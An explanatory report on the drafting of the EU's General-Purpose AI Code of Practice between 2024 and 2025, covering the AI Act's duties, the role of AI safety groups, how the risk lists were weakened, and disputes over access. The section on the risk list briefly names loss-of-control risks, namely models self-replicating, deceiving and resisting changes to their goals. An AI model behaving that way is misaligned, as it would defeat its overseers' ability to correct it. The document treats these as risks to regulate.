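# AI safety organisations and the drafting of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

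## How the Code was to be written, and which safety groups took part (August to November 2024)

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary document that sets out how makers of large AI models can comply with the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Thirteen independent experts wrote it between autumn 2024 and July 2025. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these companies, appointed the experts and ran the process. About a thousand people and organisations signed up to comment on the drafts, including a few AI safety organisations, which are non-profits concerned mainly with severe risks from advanced AI: the Future of Life Institute, The Future Society, SaferAI and Pour Demain. Several of these later complained that the drafts had grown weaker and that the companies had better access to the drafters than anyone else.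 The fairness of the complaint about access depends largely on what the law and the AI Office had promised at the start.

### What providers must do, and why a voluntary text matters

A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. The company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market is its provider. The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024), which opened the drafting, summarised what the AI Act requires of providers. Under Article 53, each must keep technical documentation up to date, give information to the companies that build on its model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training content.

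The EU Artificial Intelligence Act places heavier duties on providers of models with systemic risk, a risk of large-scale harm that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this risk once a model's training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of total computation. Article 55 requires these providers to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect both the models and their physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

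Article 55's instructions are brief and do not settle which risks a provider has to examine, who should do the testing, or how much evidence is enough. EU product law usually leaves such detail to harmonised standards, technical rules that European standards bodies draw up at the Commission's request. Farrell and Shamir (2024), in *An introduction to Codes of Practice for the AI Act*, noted that drafting standards can take three years or longer and expected none for general-purpose models before August 2027. The duties applied from August 2025, and the Code was to fill the gap. Farrell and Shamir thought it would probably also become the basis of the later standards, so a measure dropped from the Code might be left out of the rules for a long time.

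Signing the Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), a company that signs can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, and officials will focus their enforcement on whether it follows the Code. A company that opts out of one chapter loses this benefit for the matters that chapter covers. A company that does not sign must demonstrate compliance by other adequate means, report its measures to the AI Office, and explain why they suffice, for instance with a gap analysis that compares them with the Code's. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models.

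The European Commission can fine providers. *Article 101*, in the Commission's edition of the Act, caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must take commitments under a code into account when it sets the amount. It gave providers a first year without fines, which ended on 2 August 2026.

Signing the Code does not bring a "presumption of conformity", which Article 55 reserves for harmonised standards. In early commentary, Farrell and Shamir wrote that compliance with the Code would bring one. Laura Caroli was more exact in *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an analysis of the first draft for the Washington think tank CSIS. She wrote that the Code would have similar effects, although the law does not allow anyone to call them a presumption.

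### "Participate" and "support"

*Article 56* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act sets out the rules for drafting the Code. Under its third paragraph, the AI Office "may invite all providers of general-purpose AI models", together with national authorities, "to participate in the drawing-up", and civil society organisations, industry, academia and other stakeholders "may support the process".

Both sentences use "may", so even providers had no right to an invitation. But they give the role of participating to the providers that the Code would regulate and to the authorities, while everyone else has a supporting role. That second group includes civil society, industry in general and downstream providers, the companies that build products on somebody else's model. *Recital 116*, as the European Commission publishes it, makes a similar distinction. (Recitals are the explanatory preamble to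 an EU law.) All providers "could be invited to participate", while the AI Office "could, where appropriate, consult with civil society organisations".

This wording weakens any complaint that unequal access broke the Act. Paragraph 4 offers critics somewhat more, since the AI Office must aim for codes that take "due account" of everyone with a stake, including people affected by AI. But this duty is soft and concerns the content of the finished text, so it gives nobody a right to attend meetings. MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* argues that the process contradicted a call in Article 56 for "involvement of all interested parties", a phrase that the Article does not contain.

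A complaint about access is therefore better based on the AI Office's promises of July 2024, which went well beyond the legal minimum. The AI Office described the process as "inclusive and transparent", opened it to all eligible stakeholders, and promised to let everyone see the exchanges between the drafters and the companies. Caroli reports that officials first leaned towards drafting in private and changed their plans after public and political pressure.

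### The formal design

On 30 July 2024 the AI Office launched a written consultation, open to anyone until 18 September, and a separate call for people and organisations who wanted to follow the drafting to the end. The European Commission's *Have Your Say on Trustworthy General-Purpose AI* (2024) gave 25 August as the deadline for that call. Nobody, including the drafters, would be paid.

The conditions for taking part depended on the type of applicant. Providers had to show existing or planned operations in the EU. Academics, independent experts and "related organisations with relevant expertise" needed only the expertise and could be based anywhere. Other stakeholder organisations, including civil society groups, needed a presence in the EU, a legitimate interest, and evidence that they represented a wider group. That last requirement suits a consumer federation or an authors' society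 better than a small think tank without members, so an AI safety organisation could probably qualify more easily through its expertise.

The participants the AI Office admitted formed the Plenary, which first met online on 30 September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants. According to Caroli, individual experts and academics made up more than two-thirds, industry 21% and model providers 4%. If those categories do not overlap, everyone else, including civil society and rightsholders, made up less than a tenth. The Commission's final count for the whole process is over 1,400 participants, including member states' representatives.

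The Plenary split into four working groups, and participants could join as many as they liked. Working group 1 covered transparency and copyright. The other three covered only models that carry systemic risk. Group 2 worked on identifying and assessing risks, group 3 on technical mitigations, including cybersecurity, and group 4 on risk management inside the companies. According to Farrell and Shamir, each organisation could send only one representative.

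The 13 chairs and vice-chairs, together called "the chairs" here, drafted the Code. The AI Office chose them for expertise and independence, and they could have no financial interest in the outcome. Nuria Oliver and Alexander Peukert led group 1, Matthias Samwald group 2, the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio group 3, and Marietje Schaake, a fellow at Stanford, group 4. Several of the vice-chairs came from the same small field as the safety organisations and were already familiar with their concerns. Markus Anderljung was director of policy and research at the Centre for the Governance of AI, Daniel Privitera ran the KIRA Center, and Alexander Zacherl had worked at the UK's AI Safety Institute.

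The chairs circulated each draft, the working groups discussed it online, and participants could comment in the meeting or in writing within about two weeks. The chairs then decided what to keep. Participants had no vote and did no drafting.

The AI Office invited providers to workshops with the chairs in every round, in addition to their places in the Plenary, because it considered them the "main addressees" of the Code. It promised transparency about these meetings, for example by drawing up minutes for all Plenary participants. The first workshop took place on 23 October 2024, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a European Commission page that tracked the process. This was three weeks before the first draft appeared and almost four weeks before the working groups met to discuss it. By then, other stakeholders had answered the consultation and attended the opening Plenary,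 but the companies had already discussed the Code with the chairs. Caroli predicted in November that the most relevant exchanges would happen in the workshops, making the rest of the structure "potentially less relevant", because providers were a tiny share of the Plenary and would have to carry out the rules.

| Date | Step | Written responses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July to 18 September 2024 | Public consultation | 427 |
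| 14 November 2024 | First draft | 354 |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft | 336 |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft | – |
| 10 July 2025 | Final text | – |

The chairs, Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2025), give these counts in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The counts total 1,117. The Commission counted more than 1,600 written submissions over the whole process, which leaves nearly 500 for the third draft and anything else that officials included.

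The schedule was tight for both the chairs and the participants. Comments on the first draft closed on 28 November, which left the chairs three weeks to review 354 responses and write a second draft. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) records that participants then had from 19 December to 15 January, including the Christmas holidays, to respond. The AI Office had planned to finish in April 2025, and the Act set a deadline of 2 May. The Commission did not publish the final Code until 10 July, according to its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

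### The safety organisations

Working groups 2, 3 and 4 covered nearly everything the four safety organisations cared about. It was harder for an outsider to learn who sat in which group, because the AI Office had said only that it might publish participants' names. The technical work each organisation brought is easier to trace.

The Future of Life Institute is an American non-profit, widely known for its March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Risto Uuk, who leads its EU policy and research, was first author of two papers in late 2024 that closely matched the working groups' agenda. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* draws on a review of the academic literature to list 13 categories of systemic risk and 50 contributing sources. Working group 2 had to settle a taxonomy of this kind. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic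 Risks from General-Purpose AI* reports a survey of 76 experts on 27 possible measures. Three stood out: incident reporting and the sharing of security information, third-party audits before release, and risk assessments before release. The survey records expert opinion, which is weaker evidence than a trial of the measures would be. Rishi Bommasani, a co-author of the survey paper, was a vice-chair of working group 1.

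The Future Society is a non-profit that works on AI governance in Brussels and the United States. Amin Oueslati and the executive director, Nicolas (Nick) Moës, spoke for it on the Code. In 2023, while EU legislators were negotiating the Act, it published a proposal for tiered obligations, with the strictest reserved for the most capable models. The Act's separate treatment of systemic risk follows a similar idea.

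SaferAI, which Siméon Campos founded and where Malcolm Murray leads research, concentrates on risk management. It criticised the AI industry and also advised some companies in it. Campos (2025) said in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk given after the Code was finished, that SaferAI advises governments and companies, rates AI developers' safety frameworks, and helped the Emirati firm G42 write its own.

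SaferAI's main technical contribution was a risk management framework for advanced AI, published in February 2025, between the second and third drafts. Its premise is that industries as different as aviation, chemicals and nuclear power have converged on the same steps. A company identifies the ways its product could cause harm, analyses how likely and how severe each one is, and compares the result with a limit it set in advance. If the risk is too high, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. Campos contrasted this with AI companies' habit of picking a few risks to test for, often without describing the scenario that worried them. The final Code uses the same process, and Campos said that it had "largely improved upon" SaferAI's version. The chairs may not have taken the idea from SaferAI, since the process is standard practice in other industries and several of the chairs knew the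 subject well.

Pour Demain, a non-profit think tank with Swiss roots, took part through Jimmy Farrell, its EU AI policy lead, who co-wrote the explainer on codes of practice with Afek Shamir. Its most specific request was that evaluators get more than black-box access, which only lets them send a model inputs and read its outputs. OpenMined's *Model Access for Evaluations* describes a policy brief in which Pour Demain argued that black-box access is insufficient for a thorough evaluation under the Code and called for two further kinds. "De facto white-box" access lets evaluators run tests on a model's inner workings without taking possession of the model, and "outside-the-box" access covers material such as documentation of how the company trained it. OpenMined had an interest in the argument because it builds software for this sort of controlled access, and the brief cited OpenMined's work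 with the UK AI Safety Institute as a sign that secure access is technically feasible.

Pour Demain was still relaxed about the process. Farrell and Shamir updated their explainer on 30 October 2024, a week after the first provider workshop. They repeated the Commission's reason for giving providers the extra meetings, and its promise of minutes, without objecting. They also noted that the published drafting timeline was already out of date and that they could not share the new one for confidentiality reasons.

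## What was weakened between the first and third drafts (November 2024 to April 2025)

The chairs published three drafts in four months, weakening some of the parts on systemic risk but not others. Between the first draft and the third, they removed discrimination from the list of risks that every provider must assess, dropped performance indicators and made publication conditional. They loosened external evaluation in the second draft and tightened it again in the third. All three drafts required providers to assess loss of control and chemical, biological and nuclear risks, the safety organisations' main concern. The chairs also cut the copyright measures from eleven to six, which mattered mostly to authors' groups.

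The quotations in the table come from the chairs' *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* and *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

| | First draft | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk list | Six risks that signatories "will treat" as systemic | Five risks that they "commit to treating" as systemic | Four mandatory risks, with others "for potential consideration" |
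| External evaluation before release | "sufficient independent expert testing" | Only for "a subset of the systemic risks" | "for all systemic risks identified", with exemptions |
| Performance indicators | Planned for later drafts | More than two dozen "potential" ones | None |
| Publication | Frameworks and risk reports, with redactions | The same, or similar documents such as model cards | Only "where necessary" to assess and mitigate risk |

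### The risk list

Most of a provider's other duties depend on the risk list, because the later analysis, limits and tests cover only the risks the provider has identified.

The first draft listed six risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. In the second, the chairs folded automated AI research into loss of control, which left five. They also strengthened the supplementary list. Under the first draft, signatories "may identify" further risks such as large-scale privacy infringements, but the second required them to consider a set of additional risks that now included child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images.

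The third draft kept four risks that providers had to assess: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A provider had to assess any other risk only if it could reasonably foresee the risk and the risk was "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of its model. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models.

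The remaining risks were not strictly optional, because a provider "shall" select any that met both conditions. The chairs obscured this by describing the supplementary list as risks that "providers may choose to assess". Each provider would also have judged for itself whether a risk met the conditions, so the practical difference between a mandatory and an optional assessment may have been small. But it had to document its choice in the report it sent to the AI Office, which would have given officials something to challenge.

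The entry on loss of control grew from a single line in the first draft, about the inability to control powerful autonomous models. By the third draft it covered self-replication, deception, resistance to changes in a model's goals, and AI research by models that could produce dangerous successors. The chairs renamed it "loss of human oversight" in the second draft but restored the original name after participants said the original was clearer.

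Manipulation was still on the list in the third draft but no longer covered political risks. The first draft mentioned disinformation, election interference and loss of trust in the media, and the second kept election interference. The third defined the risk as the "targeted distortion of the behaviour of persons" and moved risks to democratic processes onto the supplementary list.

### Discrimination, draft by draft

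Suppose a provider releases a model, and companies across Europe build it into software that ranks job applicants. The model tends to mark down applicants from certain ethnic groups.

The first draft required the provider to treat large-scale illegal discrimination as a systemic risk. The provider had to work out how its model could cause such discrimination and how likely that was, and to define what level of severity would be intolerable without safeguards. Independent experts would have tested the model before release, and the provider would have published its report with any necessary redactions.

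The second draft still required providers to assess the risk of discrimination, but only when it arose from the model's own tendencies, not from intentional misuse. The hiring case still fits, because the chairs gave "high-stakes automated decision systems" as an example. Providers had to define what level of this risk was unacceptable. They needed an outside assessor only if they could not show that their model was no riskier than those already on the market, or if they lacked the expertise to do the assessment themselves.

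Under the third draft, the provider would first have asked whether the discrimination was specific to its model's high-impact capabilities. It could plausibly have answered no, because much simpler software can also discriminate in hiring. It would then not have had to produce a risk scenario, set acceptance criteria or get an external assessment for discrimination. "Discriminatory bias" remained in an appendix, but only as a possible source of the risks that the provider had selected.

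Google and Microsoft had asked for this change in identical wording, which suggests that they coordinated or worked from a common text. It does not establish that they persuaded the chairs, who gave their own reasons. The chairs wrote that they had "sharpened" the list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They called the removed risks serious but "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", including the EU's data protection law and its two main laws on online platforms.

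The first reason has a basis in the Act, which defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The definition also mentions negative effects on fundamental rights, and Recital 110 gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples. In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), the digital-rights group Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe objected to the chairs' narrow reading. It argued that they had added a second condition, because a model already has to cross the Act's threshold before any of these duties apply. It also denied that discrimination is unrelated to capability, citing research in which larger models understood African American English better and were more prejudiced against its speakers. That finding concerns one dialect, but if it holds more widely, some discrimination would meet the chairs'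 own test.

CDT then reviewed the other laws. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the Digital Markets Act binds only designated "gatekeepers". How data protection law applies to AI models was still under discussion. The AI Act's rules for finished products are broader and cover the hiring example, since the Act classes recruitment software as high-risk. But they apply to the software's maker, and only to risks that it can reasonably reduce through its own design or by supplying technical information. The maker may be unable to remove a bias that comes from somebody else's model. CDT noted that the third draft would have had model providers document their bias-detection measures without disclosing them to such companies.

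Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, compared general-purpose models to car engines. Regulators set safety standards for the engine itself instead of dealing with its safety separately for each vehicle built around it. The comparison works best for faults present in every product built on a model. Discrimination also depends on how a customer uses the model, so a company using it for hiring would share responsibility with the model's provider.

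### Who objected to the shorter list

Legislators and rights groups complained the loudest. On 25 March 2025 the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, along with the former Spanish minister who had represented the member states, wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology. *Don’t water down Europe’s AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn* (Meyer, 2025), a Fortune article, published the letter in full. The negotiators called it "dangerous, undemocratic" to reinterpret an agreed law through a code of practice. In their view, the chairs had confused which models the rules cover with which risks the providers of those models must assess.

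The letter is good evidence of what the negotiators meant to agree, but weaker evidence of what the law requires, because the definition they adopted includes the words the chairs relied on. The letter's description of the duties as "entirely voluntary" also does not account for the conditional "shall".

Brando Benifei, the first signatory, told Meyer he thought the United States was applying pressure. Virkkunen had previously insisted that the EU applies its technology rules fairly to companies from every country. Benifei had met the AI Office on the day of the letter and left hopeful that the chairs would reverse the changes. Marietje Schaake, one of the chairs, responded warmly to the letter's suggestions on the law's scope and did not defend the draft.

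*Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a letter to Virkkunen from 16 organisations and individuals, followed within days. Most of the signatories worked on digital rights, children's rights or related research. Two AI safety organisations, The Future Society (represented by Toni Lorente) and Pour Demain, also signed. The Future of Life Institute and SaferAI did not, but this does not imply that they approved of the draft, since the letter dealt with fundamental rights and sexual abuse material, which are outside their usual work.

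By signing the joint letter, The Future Society and Pour Demain defended risks other than the ones that had brought them into the process. The letter argued that a list that included loss of control but omitted fundamental rights would mislead providers about their duties. It did not ask the chairs to drop loss of control in exchange for adding fundamental rights.

The chairs had defended the shorter list, saying that they wanted to make compliance as easy as possible by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. The signatories replied that only one of the company frameworks the chairs cited aimed to address human rights and child sexual abuse material in a meaningful way. This helps to explain which risks stayed on the list. Companies had already begun to assess whether their models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, so these entries required less new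 work. The signatories feared that the chairs were "under huge pressure to minimise the Code to gain maximum sign up".

Others thought the mandatory list was still too long, or wrongly chosen. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, proposed moving harmful manipulation to the supplementary risks as well. It argued that manipulation is hard to measure in the model alone because it depends mostly on how a company deploys the model, and that the AI Act already prohibits manipulative systems.

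Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models, objected to the selection of mandatory risks. *EU AI Act*, its comments on the third draft, repeated concerns the company had raised in response to the first. Hugging Face wanted companies to concentrate on more immediate risks rather than predict the state of the technology years ahead. Rights groups also wanted more attention to present harms, but they asked the chairs to add these to the list. Hugging Face's position was a greater threat to the safety organisations because the company was challenging entries they wanted to keep.

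### Indicators and publication

The chairs had planned to attach key performance indicators to the safety measures, so that officials could check whether a provider was carrying out the measures. The first draft had no indicators, for lack of time. The second draft proposed some, including that a provider define an unacceptable level for 100% of the risks it identified, and that it give outside researchers access to a released model within 30 days of a formal request.

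In March the chairs removed all the indicators and told participants not to expect any in the final text. They explained that some participants had read the indicators as compulsory, which the chairs had not intended. They also dropped one because it was "vulnerable to specification gaming", meaning that a company could meet the target without doing the underlying work.

The loss was smaller than it looks from the numbers, because many of the indicators measured paperwork, and a company can document every procedure and still run poor tests. The chairs also still required providers to define an unacceptable level for each of the four mandatory risks. But they dropped the 30-day deadline for access. They also dropped the aim of having companies define risk levels on a "fixed and comparable scale", which they now thought contradicted the flexibility they had given companies. They replaced a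 fixed six-month cycle of re-evaluation with triggers such as a material change in the model.

Incident reporting requirements, by contrast, became stricter. The second draft only encouraged providers to report near-misses, while the third required them to include any known near-misses in their reports on serious incidents. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* objected that the Act covers only incidents that have happened.

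The third draft weakened the publication requirements more clearly. The first two drafts required a provider to publish its safety framework, which sets out how it manages systemic risk, and a report on each model or a similar document. The third required this only where publication was necessary for assessing and mitigating risk. The chairs said this was closer to the Act, and Article 55 indeed contains no duty to publish such reports. They also acknowledged that publishing them was already common practice in the industry. The old wording would therefore have required little extra from most companies, and its main value would have been to stop one from withholding information about a troublesome model. CDT complained that the new wording made non-disclosure the default.

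The first draft had providers send the AI Office their risk reports before deciding whether to release a model, in the same version they used internally. Providers feared this would become a system of prior approval. In the second draft, the chairs made the report due only when the model reached the market and no longer required it to match the internal version.

### External evaluation

The safety organisations had the most to gain from the provisions on outside testing, which were stricter in several respects in the third draft than in the second.

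The first draft made the broadest commitment to independent testing but gave the least detail. It required providers to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for instance by the AI Office or third-party evaluators. The chairs had not decided what counted as sufficient, and they asked participants when such testing might be unnecessary or counterproductive.

Providers replied that there were still few capable evaluators and that compulsory testing could be onerous. Other participants insisted on mandatory tests. As a compromise, the chairs required outside assessment risk by risk in the second draft, under the two conditions from the hiring example. A provider that found no qualified assessor after a good-faith search could rely on its own tests and explain why.

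In the third draft, the chairs required external assessment of every risk the provider had identified, unless the provider had derived the model from one already shown to be safe or the model was "similarly safe as or safer than" another on the market. For example, if a model surpassed its predecessors only at hacking, a provider with enough in-house expertise could have limited outside testing to cyber offence under the second draft. Under the third, the model's hacking ability would have disqualified it from exemption, and outsiders would have had to assess all four mandatory risks.

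The exemption let a provider compare its model with one released before 2 May 2025, even if that older model had never gone through the Code's risk process. The chairs also delayed the start of the duty until 2 November 2025 because of the shortage of evaluators. A provider could turn down assessors who would not protect its confidential information. If that left it with none, it had to count the missing assessment as extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk was acceptable.

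After releasing a model, providers would have had to give researchers free access to it, including to versions without some of its safeguards, and not retaliate against them. In most cases, providers could have asked researchers to withhold findings for no more than 30 days, compared with 60 in one of the second draft's indicators.

CDT welcomed the stronger requirement but pointed to a gap, which The Future Society and Pour Demain also raised by signing the joint letter. Before release, assessors had to examine only the risks that the provider had identified, not those it had missed or chosen to leave out. The gap also matters for the subjects the safety organisations work on, because a new model may be dangerous in a way that its provider did not anticipate. The research programme after release would have allowed a wider search, but only once the public was already using the model.

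The third draft also seems to have moved towards the deeper access for evaluators that Pour Demain wanted, since *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* criticised the draft's emphasis on full or partial ("white- or grey-box") access.

The same paper proposed that the chairs make all external assessment voluntary. It argued that the Act requires evaluation without prescribing who performs it, and that Recital 114 allows internal or external testing. This is a reasonable reading of the Act, but a less decisive argument against requiring external assessment in a voluntary code. Under the paper's proposal, the code would have encouraged outside assessment only where a model posed additional risk, the provider lacked the expertise to assess it, and a qualified assessor was available. A large company with its own testing team would almost never have met all three conditions.

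## The dispute over access and the closed final months (April to July 2025)

Comments on the third draft closed on 30 March 2025, and the chairs took another three months to finish the Code. Most participants saw no new text in that time. Providers had private workshops with the chairs, which the AI Office announced. Critics also began to make a more serious allegation, that a few American companies had read later versions of the text, but they named no source.

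### The lobbying investigation

On 30 April two groups that monitor corporate lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and the German organisation LobbyControl, published a joint investigation, *Coded for Privileged Access*. It draws on interviews with insiders and on lobby papers, including confidential ones that Google and Microsoft had sent to member states. The papers show what the companies wanted changed, but the evidence on access comes mostly from the interviews, and several interviewees stayed anonymous.

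According to the investigators, the AI Office invited 15 American companies to the provider workshops, nearly half of the total, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. It also invited European developers such as France's Mistral AI. The list of invitations does not show who attended. About 350 other organisations, including rights groups, small businesses and academics, had to rely on the working groups and the Plenary.

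In those meetings, participants sent questions beforehand through Slido, an online polling tool, and voted for the ones they most wanted answered. The AI Office normally took the ten most popular. Participants could not unmute themselves or post comments. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a human rights organisation, said they could react to a speaker only with emojis. Some people were able to speak, but they had to apply for a slot, and the deadline could fall before they received the document they wanted to discuss.

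Nicole Pfister Fetz, who runs the European Writers' Council, a federation of writers' associations, asked for a list of individual participants but did not get one. She wrote down the names on her screen and looked people up afterwards to find possible allies. The Council stood by this account in *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025), confirming that she and a colleague had spoken to the investigators.

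The timetable was hardest on small organisations. The third draft came almost a month late and without warning, and participants had 19 days to respond. Many non-profits had only one or two people to follow the whole process. An anonymous source at a non-profit working on AI governance said that large technology companies had more policy staff than all the civil society organisations combined. This was probably a figure of speech, but the companies clearly had more resources.

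Other claims rest on anonymous sources alone. One is that the AI Office sometimes avoided controversial questions even when they had enough votes, which is hard to check without records of the meetings. Another is that participants never received minutes of the provider workshops. The second claim matters more because the AI Office had promised minutes to the whole Plenary, though only "high-level" ones. When the European Commission announced the first workshop, it said the discussions would follow the Chatham House rule, under which people may repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it.

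The claim that the AI Office did not send the minutes is anonymous but credible. If the Office had sent them, it could easily have disproved the claim by giving the date. The Commission did not answer the investigators before they published, and its later reply to the press, as reported, did not mention minutes. High-level minutes under that rule would probably not have shown which company asked for what, so participants may have lost less than it seems.

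The number of workshops is the best evidence of unequal treatment, because it comes partly from people who were happy with the process. Campos, who calls the Code a major success, counted more than ten workshops with providers, whereas civil society had one. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, thanked the chairs for holding that workshop in its *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025), which dates it to 24 March 2025. By then the chairs had published all three drafts, and the last comment period had six days left. Van der Geest said participants learned at the workshop that only minor changes were still possible, and BEUC also acknowledged that there was little room for substantial ones.

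The European Commission counts 40 workshops over the whole process. Most of the others were presumably working group meetings, which providers could also attend.

### The replies

The AI Office's justification was that providers are the Code's main addressees, which is a good reason to meet them. Only a company that trains these models can tell the chairs how long an evaluation takes or whether a security measure would work on its systems, and it may be reluctant to discuss this in front of a thousand people. Confidentiality is a weaker argument for workshops that all the providers attended together, since a company has at least as much reason to keep its secrets from competitors as from a consumer group. The need to consult providers also does not explain why civil society waited until late March for its own workshop.

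The Commission went further and denied any inequality. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had been able to take part "through the same channels", according to Kroet's Euronews article *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. The second claim is hard to reconcile with workshops that only providers could attend.

In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google complained that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. They did outnumber developers, but participants had no vote on the text, so a majority could do little except choose the questions on Slido. Civil society, like the developers, was a small minority in the Plenary.

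Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain told the investigators that the arrangement "could be seen as a compromise", since the AI Office had given the providers direct access but had also included civil society, which he correctly noted the Act did not require. Campos was more positive. He thought that few people understand risk management for the most advanced models, and that leaving the drafting to experts was key to the result.

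BEUC praised the "openness and constructive approach" of the chairs throughout, but found significant shortcomings in the third draft. Its praise is compatible with most of the complaints, because Van der Geest and Pfister Fetz objected mainly to meeting rules, missing lists and late documents. These were largely the responsibility of the AI Office rather than the chairs, who wrote the text.

The safety organisations may also have had an easier time than other non-profits. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some participants welcomed how inclusive the process was but found its speed and the technical knowledge it required to be barriers. SaferAI and Pour Demain worked on the technical questions full-time. Their subjects also met less opposition from companies. The anonymous source at the AI governance non-profit said that companies had resisted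 external evaluation and risk mitigation, but that this was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright".

### The consultants and the Ombudsman

The investigators also looked at the firms the Commission had hired to help the AI Office run the process: the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. All three had ties to companies the Code would regulate.

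In 2023, Wavestone announced that Microsoft had chosen it to help French companies adopt Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. It received a Microsoft "Partner of the Year" award at the end of 2024, while it was working on the Code. Earlier reports had described Wavestone as having no model providers among its clients. That may be literally true, since its clients here are the companies adopting Copilot, but Wavestone still earns money when Copilot sells. Accenture, which bought Intellera in April 2024, calls itself a key partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. CEPS had Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its corporate members, who pay between €15,000 and €30,000 a year.

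These ties are on the public record, but the consultants' work for the AI Office is less clear. Insiders said they managed relations with participants, handled communications, collected questions for meetings, and reviewed or summarised written comments for use in the drafting. The last task would have given them the most influence, because the chairs had hundreds of responses to read in a few weeks and may have relied on summaries. Nobody has presented a summary that misrepresented a comment. Wavestone refused to describe its tasks, citing its customers' privacy, and the other two did not reply.

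Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management at the University of Vaasa in Finland, told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest and that the Commission has wide discretion over whom it hires. He thought the arrangement was "not illegal" but possibly problematic from a democratic point of view. He considered it important to know whether the firms had declared their ties and whether the Commission had checked.

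The two campaign groups put further questions to the Commission and got no response, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025). They announced that they would complain on 4 June 2025 to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. According to Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, they argued that Wavestone and Intellera had a direct commercial interest in the rules. The Commission's tender had excluded bidders whose conflicting interests might harm their work, so the groups believed the Commission should have refused the two firms the contract.

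By December 2026 there was no public sign that the complaint had led to a decision or an inquiry into the consultants. The Ombudsman did open a separate inquiry concerning the Code, but it is unrelated to the consultants. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* shows that it began with a member of the European Parliament, who believed that the Code wrongly exempts some providers from recording their energy use. The Ombudsman asked for a first meeting with the Commission by 20 March 2026.

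An earlier case suggests that the campaigners would have struggled to win outright. The Commission had given the asset manager BlackRock a contract in an area of investment relevant to BlackRock's clients. The Ombudsman at the time, Emily O'Reilly, called the Commission's conclusion that it had no legal reason to exclude the company "questionable". But she did not find maladministration, Agence Europe reported.

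### Staying or walking out

The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders left the process on 2 April 2025. It said it was leaving because the Code had no safeguards for the right to information and the technology industry had "overwhelming influence" over the drafting, according to Agence Europe's *Reporters Without Borders pulls out of European ‘AI Code of Practice’ negotiations*. Its concerns included deepfakes, propaganda and inaccurate information produced by language models, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. The third draft listed none of these as a separate item among the four risks it required every provider to assess.

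Others found it harder to decide whether to stay. An anonymous civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that by staying, organisations let the Commission "rubber stamp" the result, but that if they left, nobody would be there to defend the minimum requirements. The Commission could present the Code as the joint work of more than a thousand people, including those who thought the Commission had ignored them.

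Reporters Without Borders left the drafting process in April, three days after the last comment period closed, so it gave up little beyond the closing meeting. Its departure drew press attention that another written comment would not have. If it had left in December, it would have missed two rounds of comments.

The safety organisations had more reason to stay. Loss of control and biological weapons were still on the mandatory list, the third draft had strengthened external evaluation, and Google, Microsoft and others were still pressing for changes. None of the four appears to have withdrawn. The Future of Life Institute described itself as a participant in July, and The Future Society complained publicly but did not leave.

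### April to July

The Commission missed the Act's 2 May deadline for the Code. The US government's mission to the EU had written to the Commission objecting to the Code. The AI Office told participants by email to expect the final text "ahead of August 2025".

In *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a brief for the European Policy Centre in Brussels, Torchio and Goodger (2025) reported that experts from the working groups complained of a distinct lack of transparency in the final months. The experts said this had not been so at the beginning and that the change came around the time of the third draft. Torchio and Goodger concluded that the Commission had, for the most part, managed the process skilfully.

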